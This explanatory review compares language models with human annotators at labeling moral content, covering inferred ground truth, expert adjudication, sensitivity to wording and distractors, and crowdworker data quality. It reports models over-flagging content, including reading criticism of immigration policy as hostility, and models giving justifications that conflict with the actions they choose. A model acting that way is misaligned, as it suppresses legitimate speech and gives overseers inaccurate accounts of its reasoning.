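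*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, from Landowska's Kozminski University, argues that misses are worse than false alarms. It compares the models to a vigilant guard at a concert, who may annoy people but is less likely to let in someone dangerous. This is reasonable for threats and calls to violence. But the five foundations cover praise for loyalty as well as abuse, and failing to notice that a comment appeals to tradition puts nobody in danger. If the labels are used as training data, a false alarm gives the model a wrong example to learn from, just as a miss does.

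### How far to trust the inferred truth

The main weakness of the test is that the annotators being scored, including the model, also supply the labels used to determine the right answers. News passages had an average of only 1.3 human annotations each, so an added model supplied more than 40% of the labels. If a passage has one human label and the model disagrees with it, the calculation can easily count the model's mistake as the human's. The models' very high ranks on news deserve less weight for this reason, although contributing labels doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-5 mini, which Skorski and Landowska also tested on news, scored slightly below the median crowdworker on authority, loyalty and sanctity.

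The method also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If Ben and Carl both tend to miss sarcasm and neither flags a sarcastic comment, the formula counts this as two pieces of evidence when it is only one. Annotators who miss the same things can thus make a more perceptive colleague seem to flag comments wrongly.

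Models share errors too. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the coherence of replies to hate speech, two models reached 0.76 with each other but no more than 0.21 with experts. If researchers added several such models as annotators at once, the models' shared mistakes would reinforce one another. Skorski and Landowska avoided this by adding one model at a time, though this meant they scored each model against a slightly different inferred truth.

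The assumption seems to hold better in some data. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two models jointly chose the main value expressed in each of 1,000 Russian texts, and two people then chose independently from the same ten values. The people agreed with each other on 62.4% of texts, but a person's choice matched the models' label 78.1% of the time. Both people chose the models' label in 61.1% of texts, so they agreed with each other on a different value in only 1.3%. We would expect this if the models' labels were mostly right and people's mistakes were unrelated. But both models had chosen the same label for every text, which probably made the set easier than usual.

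The result can change with the rule for deciding which label is correct. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) compared models with human annotators on moral values, treating a strict majority vote as correct. Skorski and Landowska report that this study found the models superior, but object that a strict majority keeps only the less ambiguous cases. In their own earlier work, a text counted as expressing a value if any annotator marked it, and the models caught fewer cases than expected. The finding that models miss far less than people therefore depends partly on the Dawid-Skene estimate, which falls between these two rules.

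The Reddit percentile ranks are also less precise than they look. Six coders and one model make only seven places, about 14 points apart, from the 14th percentile (last) to the 100th (first). A small change in one coder's score could move a model from the 86th percentile to the 100th. The comparisons with 23 tweet annotators and 654 crowdworkers give finer rankings because they include more people.

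Even perfect labels would show only that a model can detect moral content, not that it can judge value questions well. One of the Reddit comments reads, "Anyone think Macron should dispose of the Algerian dictator?" No annotator marked any moral content, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Claude may have been right, since the comment challenges a ruler's authority. But the labels would be the same whether or not France should intervene.

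### Asking an expert to settle disagreements

Skorski and Landowska addressed the worry about inferred truth by selecting posts in which the AI had found substantially more moral content than people had. An independent expert agreed with the AI in most cases. They concluded that people systematically miss moral content that AI detects.

Having an expert adjudicate disagreements is a sensible way to test labels because it uses the expert's time where it matters most and doesn't assume that either side is right. But Skorski and Landowska chose only posts that the AI had flagged more heavily than the human annotators had, so the expert could confirm the annotators' misses but could not find the AI's. Some of their published examples are also debatable. For instance, Claude marked authority in a comment urging the owner of a stolen cat to call the police. An annotator who left authority unmarked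 may simply have had a narrower idea of what counts as an appeal to authority.

An answer key can be one-sided in the same way. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of 14 languages whether answers to questions about public issues conveyed appropriate values. Five models then rechecked the answers that people had judged appropriate. When at least four models objected to an answer, the annotators reviewed it again with the models' comments. Answers that people had flagged as inappropriate were not rechecked this way, so the procedure could correct people's misses but not their false alarms.

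An adjudicator should also not know who gave which label. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) concerns false statements by AI rather than values. In that study, two of the researchers settled disputes after seeing the original label and the reasons given by two models. If the two researchers still disagreed, a majority of five labels decided, two of which came from the models under test.

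Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, ran a better check, and the result was unfavorable to the AI. Six crowdworkers had marked whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An outside expert then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The sample included comments on which the crowdworkers had been unanimous and comments on which they had split, so the expert could find errors in either direction.

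The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of comments and with the model Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model flagged a comment that the expert did not. The expert's notes suggest this happened because Qwen3.5 sometimes read a reference to immigrants into a vague comment and sometimes treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility toward immigrants. Hakimi and colleagues warn that a moderation system that makes the second mistake could suppress legitimate political speech.

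A majority label has an advantage over a single model because pooling removes some random error. But the crowdworkers also did well individually. On average, 84.6% of those who labeled a comment agreed with the expert. Hakimi and colleagues had selected for careful workers, keeping only the six of eight recruits who passed a qualification test and checking their attention throughout. Qwen3.5 did worse than a typical screened crowdworker when judged against this one expert's labels.

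In other comparisons, models also flag more than people do, though by varying amounts. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model disagreed with the original human labels for hate speech on 1,066 texts. It flagged 748 that people had passed, and passed 270 that people had flagged.

*The Moralization Corpus* includes annotators with different amounts of experience, which helps to separate people's misses from the models' false alarms. Becker and colleagues counted a passage as moralizing if it used moral values to support a demand, and they ran five models with seven prompts each. The student assistants marked about 15 percentage points fewer passages than the experts, while the models marked 21 points more, or 59% of all passages. If the experts are the standard, the student assistants missed many cases, as Skorski and Landowska's results would suggest, but the models overcounted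 by more than the students undercounted.

The experts also agreed with one another more closely than any other group did. Since they all worked on the project, one of them as its leader, some of this agreement must come from a shared definition that outsiders found harder to apply. Their labels are therefore a good test of whether a labeler followed the guide, but they give weaker evidence about whether the guide is right.

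The models' 35 runs produced 729 false alarms and 85 misses when compared with the majority judgment of the five people. Two assistants sorted these errors by cause without knowing that models had made them. Some false alarms occurred because a passage used words like "duty" or "responsibility" neutrally, and others because the passage lacked context. In most of the misses, the model failed to recognize a demand, usually because the writer only implied it. Becker and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface cues, whereas people, especially experts, pick up more implicit moralizing.

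In many disagreements, neither side was clearly right. On 12 passages, at least 80% of the model runs disagreed with at least 80% of the people, and 10 of these were borderline cases that a reader could reasonably label either way. Hakimi and colleagues' expert agreed with the crowd less often on comments where the crowd was split (71.8%) than on those where it was unanimous (96.3%).

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern in texts from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 models labeled the texts, and they tended to disagree about the same ones. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with the students much less. Nakamura and colleagues argue that disagreement often comes from an ambiguous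 text or rule rather than a mistake, and found that clarifying one vague labeling guide increased agreement among people and between people and models. Their tasks were mostly about politics rather than morality, but the finding weakens any test that relies on one adjudicator, because a second expert is most likely to disagree with the first on the disputed texts.

A model's tendency to over-flag also depends on how researchers ask the question. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and it flagged 30.2% of them. When they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, it flagged 21.8%. They had originally split the question to help people, because people barely agreed with one another when they answered it in one step.

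Chen and colleagues saw a far larger change in the opposite direction. Their task is closer to judging than to detecting, since the model has to decide whether an answer's values are appropriate. When GPT-5.2 had only a definition, it missed 42% of the inappropriate answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the appropriate ones. When it had the annotators' checklist, on which failing any one item made an answer inappropriate, it missed 5% and wrongly flagged 63%. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 74% because most of the answers in the set were inappropriate. The checklist would have made its accuracy much worse on a set where most answers were appropriate.

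## Whether models notice what matters and stay consistent when the wording changes

Anyone who sums up the daughter's dilemma in a few sentences has already decided that the loans, the shouting and the mother's wish to keep quiet about her savings are the facts that matter. The daughter's own message might be two pages about her brother's new job, a cousin's wedding and the price of parking, with one line in the middle about the shouting. A person or a model has to notice that line to answer her well.

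Most tests of moral reasoning don't test whether a model notices what matters, because they use vignettes, short cases written for the purpose. Kilov and colleagues describe how the writer of a vignette keeps only the facts that plainly matter and leaves out distractions such as the weather. Verbs like "steal" or "lie" signal what is at stake, and the case usually ends with a question that spells out the dilemma. Readers also assume, as they would in conversation, that anything the writer mentions is relevant.

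In one published vignette, a tech reviewer receives a product that could harm its users. The vignette ends with the question of whether she should criticize the product and damage the company's reputation, or stay silent and keep her relationship with the company. A reader could list three relevant considerations just by copying them from the text. An annotator who labels real conversations has to find the considerations without that help, and Snoswell and colleagues complain that most existing tests rely on curated cases like this one.

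### Tidy cases and cluttered ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much this help matters. The first used 12 vignettes from earlier research. Six models and 22 members of the public listed up to five morally relevant features of a case, divided 100 points among them by importance and gave a reason for each. They also recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, and 590 online raters compared answers in pairs, choosing the better one on each of the five tasks.

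For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 cases from an unpublished collection, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. They removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one case, a cat rescue volunteer called Ethan visits a family that may adopt a cat. The text mentions the warm day, the recent rain, a train and some barking dogs. It also mentions that the three children are thin, that their clothes have holes, and that Ethan's boss told him to keep what he saw to himself. The word "neglect" never appears, and the researchers asked only what, if anything, Ethan should do next.

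This time, 586 raters compared answers from the same six models, another 22 members of the public, and nine moral philosophers. The researchers had recruited 12 philosophers, most of them with doctorates.

The researchers analyzed the choices with the formula that reward models use, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that one is chosen over the other. The table gives the chance that each model's answer is chosen over the public's, only where the difference was statistically significant.

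| Task | Vignettes: models above the public | Cluttered cases: significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek V3 54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% | Below: Claude 41%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45%, DeepSeek 47% |
| Weighing their importance | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Below: Claude 42%, Gemini 46% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 55% | None |
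| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Above: Gemini |

No model did significantly worse than the public on the vignettes. On the cluttered cases, three of the six did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, but none did worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The philosophers did not differ significantly from the public on any task.

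The margins were modest in both directions, although Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal". GPT-4o's best result amounts to winning 58 pairs in 100, and Claude's worst to winning 41. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately. On average, about 73% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison, whereas eight people choosing at random would average about 64%.

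In the second experiment, the researchers picked the human answers partly for identifying "substantive moral features", which is what the raters then compared. The result therefore does not show that Claude notices less than a typical layperson, and an average answer from the public might have lost to Claude.

The drop from one experiment to the other also has several possible causes. The cluttered cases were new to the models, and different people wrote the human answers. Most raters in the first experiment lived in North America, while most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. Adding clutter to a fixed set of cases would isolate its effect.

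### Newer models and irrelevant detail

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Lazar and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material changes which moral features models notice. They used eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 1,000 vignettes and cluttered them with an unrelated emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an old chat about something else. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the clean and cluttered versions, and software scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

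The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists about two unrelated cases scored about 0.61, and a much smaller, older model scored near that level in several tests, so the method can detect a failure. Clutter often changed how many features a model listed. The researchers think this was mostly because the models divided the same content more or less finely, though they cannot rule out that some moral content changed too.

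These scores are good evidence that clutter doesn't make current models lose track of the case. But 0.61 is an easy threshold to meet. A list could omit one crucial feature, such as the shouting, and still be far more similar to the original than to a list about someone else's problem. A model would also pass if it overlooked the shouting in both versions or, as the researchers acknowledge, if it gave the same generic list every time.

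No people took this test, so it does not show whether 2026 models would beat the public on cases like Ethan's. Zhu and Lazar also limit their favorable conclusion about recent models to structured dilemmas, and warn that a model could do well on these and still fail in messier settings.

The emotional stories came from an earlier study with less reassuring results. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral dilemmas and measured the probability that each of four models gave to each possible answer. In ambiguous dilemmas, the stories moved these probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. When one option was clearly better, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by about 30 points.

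Most of that 30-point drop seems to have come from adding any extra text, rather than from the text being unpleasant. In these cases, an unpleasant story lowered the probability of the better option by at most 9 points more than a neutral story did. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to it.

Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Size may therefore explain why the 2026 models were less affected by the same stories. But the two studies also measured different things. After a sad story, a model could list the same considerations but weigh them differently, which would change its verdict, and a label records only the verdict.

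### The right answer for the right reasons

A model can give the right verdict without responding to the facts that make it right. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, the *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, discusses how to distinguish this kind of moral performance from moral competence, which also requires the right reasons. They argue that evidence of competence would help people predict a model's behavior, decide how far the public should trust it, and justify any claim that it is a moral reasoner.

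They identify three obstacles to measuring it. The first is the facsimile problem, the risk that a model is only imitating moral reasoning. The second is that moral decisions depend on many moral and nonmoral considerations, whose importance changes with the context. The third is that models serve people around the world with different values, so evaluators need a standard that allows for more than one set of values.

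Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests are designed to expose imitation, for example by altering a familiar case in a way an imitator would miss. Confirmatory tests check for positive evidence that the relevant considerations produce the answer.

Rewording a case can test whether a model stays consistent or whether it notices what matters. If the daughter rephrases her question without altering any facts, the advice should stay the same. But the advice may need to change if she adds that the brother has never raised his voice.

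### Rewording that should make no difference

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model chooses between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. They relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped their order, changed the punctuation and made other small edits, for 16 versions in all.

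| Model | Answers that changed with the labels (A) and (B) | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed at random would change its answer half the time, so Llama 2's choices were no more stable than guesses. The last column is a strict test, because a model with an 85% chance of repeating its original answer on each version, independently of the others, would be consistent across all of them on only about 9% of dilemmas. But changing only the label still reversed one in five of the largest model's answers.

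Oh and Demberg also found that a model's tendency to pick one answer can look like a moral preference. In an earlier study's scenarios, the option that saved pets instead of people was labeled "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that tended to choose "Case 1" appeared to value pets over people.

The models were much more consistent when one option killed people and the other spared them. So they were inconsistent mostly on hard choices, where a model might have no settled preference between, say, an elderly man and a young woman. Changing an answer in such a case is less serious than approving of murder in one wording and condemning it in another. But a developer who asked only once could easily mistake the model's definite answer for a settled view.

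These models are old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The trials covered 20 dilemmas and tested whether a model that answers yes to "do you approve?" answers no to "do you oppose?" The models often answered inconsistently.

A model that says yes to both questions might favor the word "yes", the option printed first, or agreement with whatever the question proposes. In an ordinary yes-no question, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Huang independently varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the labels, and estimated each model's actual view of the dilemma from a graded scale.

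The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models seemed consistent when Huang simply reversed the question, but the fuller test showed that they favored one kind of verdict, however the answer was worded. Reversing the question may miss two biases that cancel each other, such as a tendency to agree with the question and a tendency to avoid the word "yes". Asking the models to reason first changed the biases without removing them.

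Huang's results also suggest that a developer could avoid much of the problem by letting a model write out its verdict instead of choosing between "yes" and "no". When a second model converted these free-text decisions into labels, converters from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. The labels also closely matched the models' answers on the graded scale, with a median correlation of 0.87.

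In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) changed the emotional framing instead. They took situations such as buying a puppy from a breeder rather than adopting one from a shelter, and added that the person felt an emotion such as joy or remorse. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest for the small model Qwen3-8B, whose ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. In a separate set of cases, Saim and Jiang had the models rate reasonable claims, such as expecting a boyfriend to take you to dinner on your anniversary, and unreasonable ones, such as expecting it after cheating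 on him. The models rated each claim on its own. In up to 20% of cases, adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones.

Saim and Jiang also gave the task to human annotators, who did not show these systematic shifts. This is one of the few direct comparisons of people and models on framing, and it favors people. How badly the models failed is debatable, though, because an emotion can be relevant. Remorse, which raised the models' ratings, suggests that someone knows they did wrong, and that might be a reason to judge them less harshly. Joy seems a weaker reason to judge buying a puppy more acceptable.

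### Small edits that change the meaning

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios resembled text the models had seen in training. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed but most of the text did not. People and models then rated both versions. The table gives average ratings for four of the scenarios, with negative numbers meaning morally bad.

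| Original | Edited version | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor could get in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves | Before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
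| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | Took the combatant's hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

GPT-4o mini rated breaking a hand and taking one differently. In the other three cases, it rated the edited version almost the same as the original, while people's opinions reversed. Schröder and colleagues found notable discrepancies even with Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses in psychology experiments.

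Shutting out a mosquito is clearly less serious than shutting out a neighbor, even though people are not always right and disagreed more about some of these odd sentences than about the originals. This looks like the facsimile problem, because the model's rating fits the familiar sentence that the new one resembles. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model might well handle the mosquito sentence correctly. The result still shows that a near-perfect match with human ratings on familiar cases can break down after a small edit.

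A larger comparison, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), found a similar result. It tested 22 models and a group of people on dilemmas that varied in their consequences, their emotional force and how close the people involved were to one another. Nearly all the models changed their choices as these factors varied. However, a model that agreed with people on the basic dilemmas did not necessarily change its choices as people did when the details changed. A developer who finds that a model's labels are close to people's on one set of cases therefore can't assume they will be as close on variations of those cases.

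### Explanations that don't fit the choice

Asking a model for its reasons might show whether it responded to the right facts, but only if those reasons fit its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that 13 models nearly always appealed to high-minded principles. Some of them, however, gave justifications that systematically conflicted with the action they chose, a pattern the paper calls "moral decoupling". For instance, a model might write that nobody may deceive a family member and then advise the daughter to lie.

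The mismatch appeared in larger and smaller models and under different prompts. Model size explained only about 5% of the variation in how sophisticated the explanations sounded. The published summary gives no rate for the mismatch, so it could be frequent or occasional in the affected models. The test also wasn't given to people, who themselves give reasons that don't support what they do.

Developers can detect when a model's reasons contradict its verdict. They could ask a second model or a person to predict the verdict from each explanation, then discard the labels where the prediction was wrong. Reasons that fit the verdict but played no part in producing it are harder to detect.

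Saim and Jiang cite Jonathan Haidt's theory that people reach most moral judgments by quick, emotional intuition and use reasoning mainly to justify them afterwards. If Haidt is right, annotators' written reasons are also an unreliable guide to what produced their labels.

### How consistent people are

People's moral judgments also depend on things that shouldn't matter. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had professional philosophers and other people judge the same moral cases in different orders. Some participants first considered diverting a runaway trolley toward one person to save five, and then pushing someone into its path. Others considered the pushing case first. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

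The second study also varied the framing by describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were again as susceptible as other academics. Encouraging participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects, and neither did expertise in the issues involved. This counts against the view that training in moral philosophy makes judgments more reliable, at least for cases like these.

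Other experiments suggest that surroundings affect how people behave. Shaw and colleagues mention findings that people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute some of this research.

These experiments don't show whether people or models are more consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested no models, Oh and Demberg gave their relabeled options to no people, and a lawnmower and a paragraph about a picnic are different kinds of distraction. When people and models took the same test, people usually did better. Saim and Jiang's annotators changed their judgments less than the models did when the emotion changed, and Schröder and colleagues' participants noticed changes in meaning that GPT-4o mini missed. Schröder and colleagues also cite Garcia and colleagues' finding that the framing of a dilemma shifted models'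 judgments more than people's. But the models in these comparisons were mostly small or old, and the strongest models Saim and Jiang tested came closest to the annotators' consistency.

Even if people and models were equally inconsistent, their errors could affect training data differently. Annotators see items in different orders and have different habits, so some of their inconsistency is random error that pooling their labels reduces. A developer who labels every item with one model and one prompt repeats the same bias across the dataset. Shuffling the options and varying the wording would turn part of that bias into random error, but this would require running the model several times on each item.

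## Speeding, inattention and falling data quality in paid labeling

People can judge a case inconsistently even while thinking hard about it, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers did. Some paid labelers, however, hardly read what they label. A model's labels may be better than theirs because these workers made little effort, not because the model has better judgment.

Crowdwork usually pays a fixed sum per task, so workers earn more per hour by working faster. Suppose a marketplace pays 50 cents for choosing the better of two 300-word replies to the daughter. Reading both takes about two and a half minutes, which works out to about $12 an hour. A worker who glances at the opening lines and clicks after 15 seconds earns $120 an hour while tasks are available.

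Clients can refuse to pay for bad work only if they recognize it. A wrong figure in a transcribed receipt is easy to prove, but a careless choice between two replies about lying to a brother looks like a sincere opinion. Academic researchers usually pay everyone who finishes, whatever the quality. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains, a careless worker can therefore keep a good approval record.

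Some careless work is obvious. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analyzed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up to take surveys for small rewards. One question asked what politicians in Washington should know about the respondent's own situation. The answers included "Pizza", "Excellent quality" and strings of random letters. About 12% of all answers were off-topic, generic praise, gibberish or apparently written by AI.

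When a task has only two buttons, careless workers can't type an obviously irrelevant answer like "Pizza", so developers have to rely on indirect signs, such as very short response times, long runs of the same answer, contradictory labels for the same item and failed checks.

### Why disagreement doesn't reveal carelessness

Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer reply A, and 30% of all the workers click at random. The random clickers split evenly, so the share choosing A is

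0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71.

Two attentive annotators would agree 68% of the time (0.80² + 0.20²), while two workers drawn from the mixed group would agree only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²).

The developer sees only a 71–29 split and 59% agreement, not the 68%. A group in which everyone read carefully and 29% preferred B would produce the same numbers, so the developer can't tell from low agreement whether workers were careless or really disagreed.

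Asking the same workers the same questions again would help distinguish a group that includes random clickers from a fully attentive one. If attentive annotators repeat their answers and random clickers repeat theirs half the time, a group with 30% random clickers will repeat its answers 85% of the time (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.50). A fully attentive group will almost always repeat its answers.

Careless workers' clicks can also follow a pattern. Mercer notes that inattentive respondents tend to pick options near the top of a list. If the careless 30% always chose the first reply, reply A would get 86% of the votes when it came first and 56% when it came second. Shuffling the order would bring its average share back to 71%.

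Shuffling would not help if careless workers chose the longer reply. Suppose 70% of annotators are attentive and 60% of those prefer A, but B is longer. A then gets only 42% of the votes (0.70 × 0.60), so the majority label is the opposite of what most attentive annotators prefer. Pooling votes would not remove this error, because the careless workers all favor the same reply.

Careless annotators also lower the average accuracy that a model has to beat. Suppose reply A is better, so attentive annotators are right 80% of the time and the mixed group of attentive and careless annotators is right 71% of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time would be more accurate than the average annotator but less accurate than the average attentive one.

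### What each check catches and misses

In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), Douglas, Ewell and Brauer gave the same survey to about 2,600 people from five sources. One was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Another, CloudResearch, recruits from that marketplace but filters out workers it considers unreliable. Prolific has its own pool of participants, and Qualtrics finds people through other companies' platforms. The fifth source was students, who took part for course credit.

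| Check | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected "strongly agree" when told to | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Recalled a color named in the consent form | 76% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Recognized the video they had been shown | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Took at least three minutes | 83% | 89% | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| Correlation between answers to a repeated question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
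| Met the combined quality standard | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |

An attention check is an instruction or easy question that anyone who reads it should get right, such as a line telling participants to select "strongly agree". Nearly all Mechanical Turk workers passed this one, and 98% could multiply three by four, but only 52% could say which of three short videos they had just been shown. If those who didn't know guessed at random, only about 28% knew the answer, compared with 75% on Prolific. The easy checks therefore missed many people who were paying little attention to the rest of the survey.

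Experienced workers also learn to spot the usual checks, so Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) avoided the standard format in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*.

Attention checks can also exclude careful people. Douglas and colleagues describe a check that asked people to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". One participant gave an unexpected but attentive answer, replying that everyone is an alien if there is life elsewhere. Someone who skips consent forms might also fail the question about the color but then read every later question closely.

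A minimum completion time catches workers who finished too quickly to have read the material. Douglas and colleagues set theirs at three minutes, the fastest an assistant could finish while still reading each question. But the median time was about ten minutes on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, despite the large difference in data quality between them. A long completion time doesn't show that a worker paid attention, because a worker can leave a page open and then click at random.

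A slow answer can also be a warning sign. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, respondents who masked their location averaged 135 seconds on four questions about politics, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary respondents. They were probably looking up the answers, which the instructions forbade. A strict minimum time would also penalize experienced annotators who recognize an easy case at once. The 20-second rule in Meincke and colleagues' study of newspaper advice was lenient enough to avoid this risk, but it missed anyone who skimmed.

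Repeated items test whether people contradict themselves. Douglas and colleagues asked twice, 21 questions apart, whether the government should invest in green energy. The two answers matched much less closely on Mechanical Turk than on the other paid platforms. Kennedy and colleagues asked for a birth year near the start and an age near the end. This method misses workers who always press the same button, unless the order of the options changes. It can also wrongly flag someone who is torn between two answers or has changed their mind. This is common on hard value questions, so easy items catch carelessness better.

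Known-answer items are questions for which the developer has settled the right answer in advance. Mercer's survey had four: whether respondents used a nonexistent social network called Fizzypress, had received payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. One in ten said they had been to the space station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

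Removing those people cut the share of respondents who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes-no questions from 7% to 1%. Poor written answers fell less, from 12% to 7%. The screening questions were good at catching people who say yes to everything, but someone who says no to everything would pass them all.

Known-answer items are harder to write for value questions. Almost any annotator will mark armed robbery as wrong, even without reading the whole question. If the developer instead uses a hard case such as the daughter's, a careful annotator may fail by disagreeing with the developer. Dropping everyone who fails would select for annotators who share the developer's views.

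Stricter screening doesn't always improve data quality. Mercer also tested an automated system that checks respondents in several ways before a survey starts. Nearly half the sample failed at least one check, but the remaining answers were about as good as those left after the four trap questions, which removed only 18%. Many of the extra people the automated system removed were therefore probably answering well enough.

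Checking respondents' identities made the data worse. When Mercer kept only those who matched a record in a national voter file, the share who habitually answered yes rose from 7% to 12%. Many careful people had declined to give their names and addresses, while some bogus respondents gave details good enough to match. A match also doesn't show that someone read the questions.

### Where quality fell

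The best-documented decline is on Mechanical Turk. In the summer of 2018, researchers began complaining about nonsensical answers, and many suspected automated programs. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared four waves of data from before, during and after that summer. They found that more participants failed validity checks during the summer and, to some extent, afterwards. A widely used personality questionnaire also became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening the data reduced these problems.

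Kennedy and colleagues looked for the cause by auditing 38 of their own surveys, with 24,930 respondents. They had requested respondents in the United States for every survey. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents either connected from abroad or masked their location. The problem predated the complaints, since the figure had already passed 15% in April 2015.

In August 2018, Kennedy and colleagues gave 576 people a survey with five quality checks. Only 2.8% of the ordinary respondents failed any of them, compared with 24% of those who masked their location and 32% of those who connected openly from abroad. Part of the decline in quality seems to have happened because different people were doing the work, rather than because the same workers became less careful. But a suspicious location is a crude sign of carelessness, because about three-quarters of the people who masked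 theirs passed every check.

In an experiment within the survey, including the suspicious respondents made the measured effects about 13% smaller, because these people responded less to the differences the researchers were testing.

Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, compared five sources of online participants in two experiments with about 4,000 people in total. The pass rates below come from an article of the same title by Gordon (2021), a co-author who works for Prolific. Without any filters, 69% of people on Prolific passed both attention checks, compared with 48% on Mechanical Turk and 22% on each of two commercial panels, Qualtrics and Dynata. The second experiment admitted only workers with at least 100 past tasks and a 95% approval rating. Mechanical Turk's pass rate was 68%, compared with 86% or higher for Prolific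 and CloudResearch.

The same experiments show how pay can encourage false reports. Participants earned a small bonus for each number puzzle they said they had solved, and nobody checked. One puzzle had no solution. In the first experiment, 16% of people on Prolific claimed to have solved it, compared with about 45% on Mechanical Turk.

Peer and colleagues had a stake in the outcome because several of them worked for Prolific. Douglas and colleagues report that an early version of the comparison had many of CloudResearch's filters turned off, and that the filtered experiment followed CloudResearch's objection. But Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, also found Prolific and CloudResearch well ahead of Mechanical Turk.

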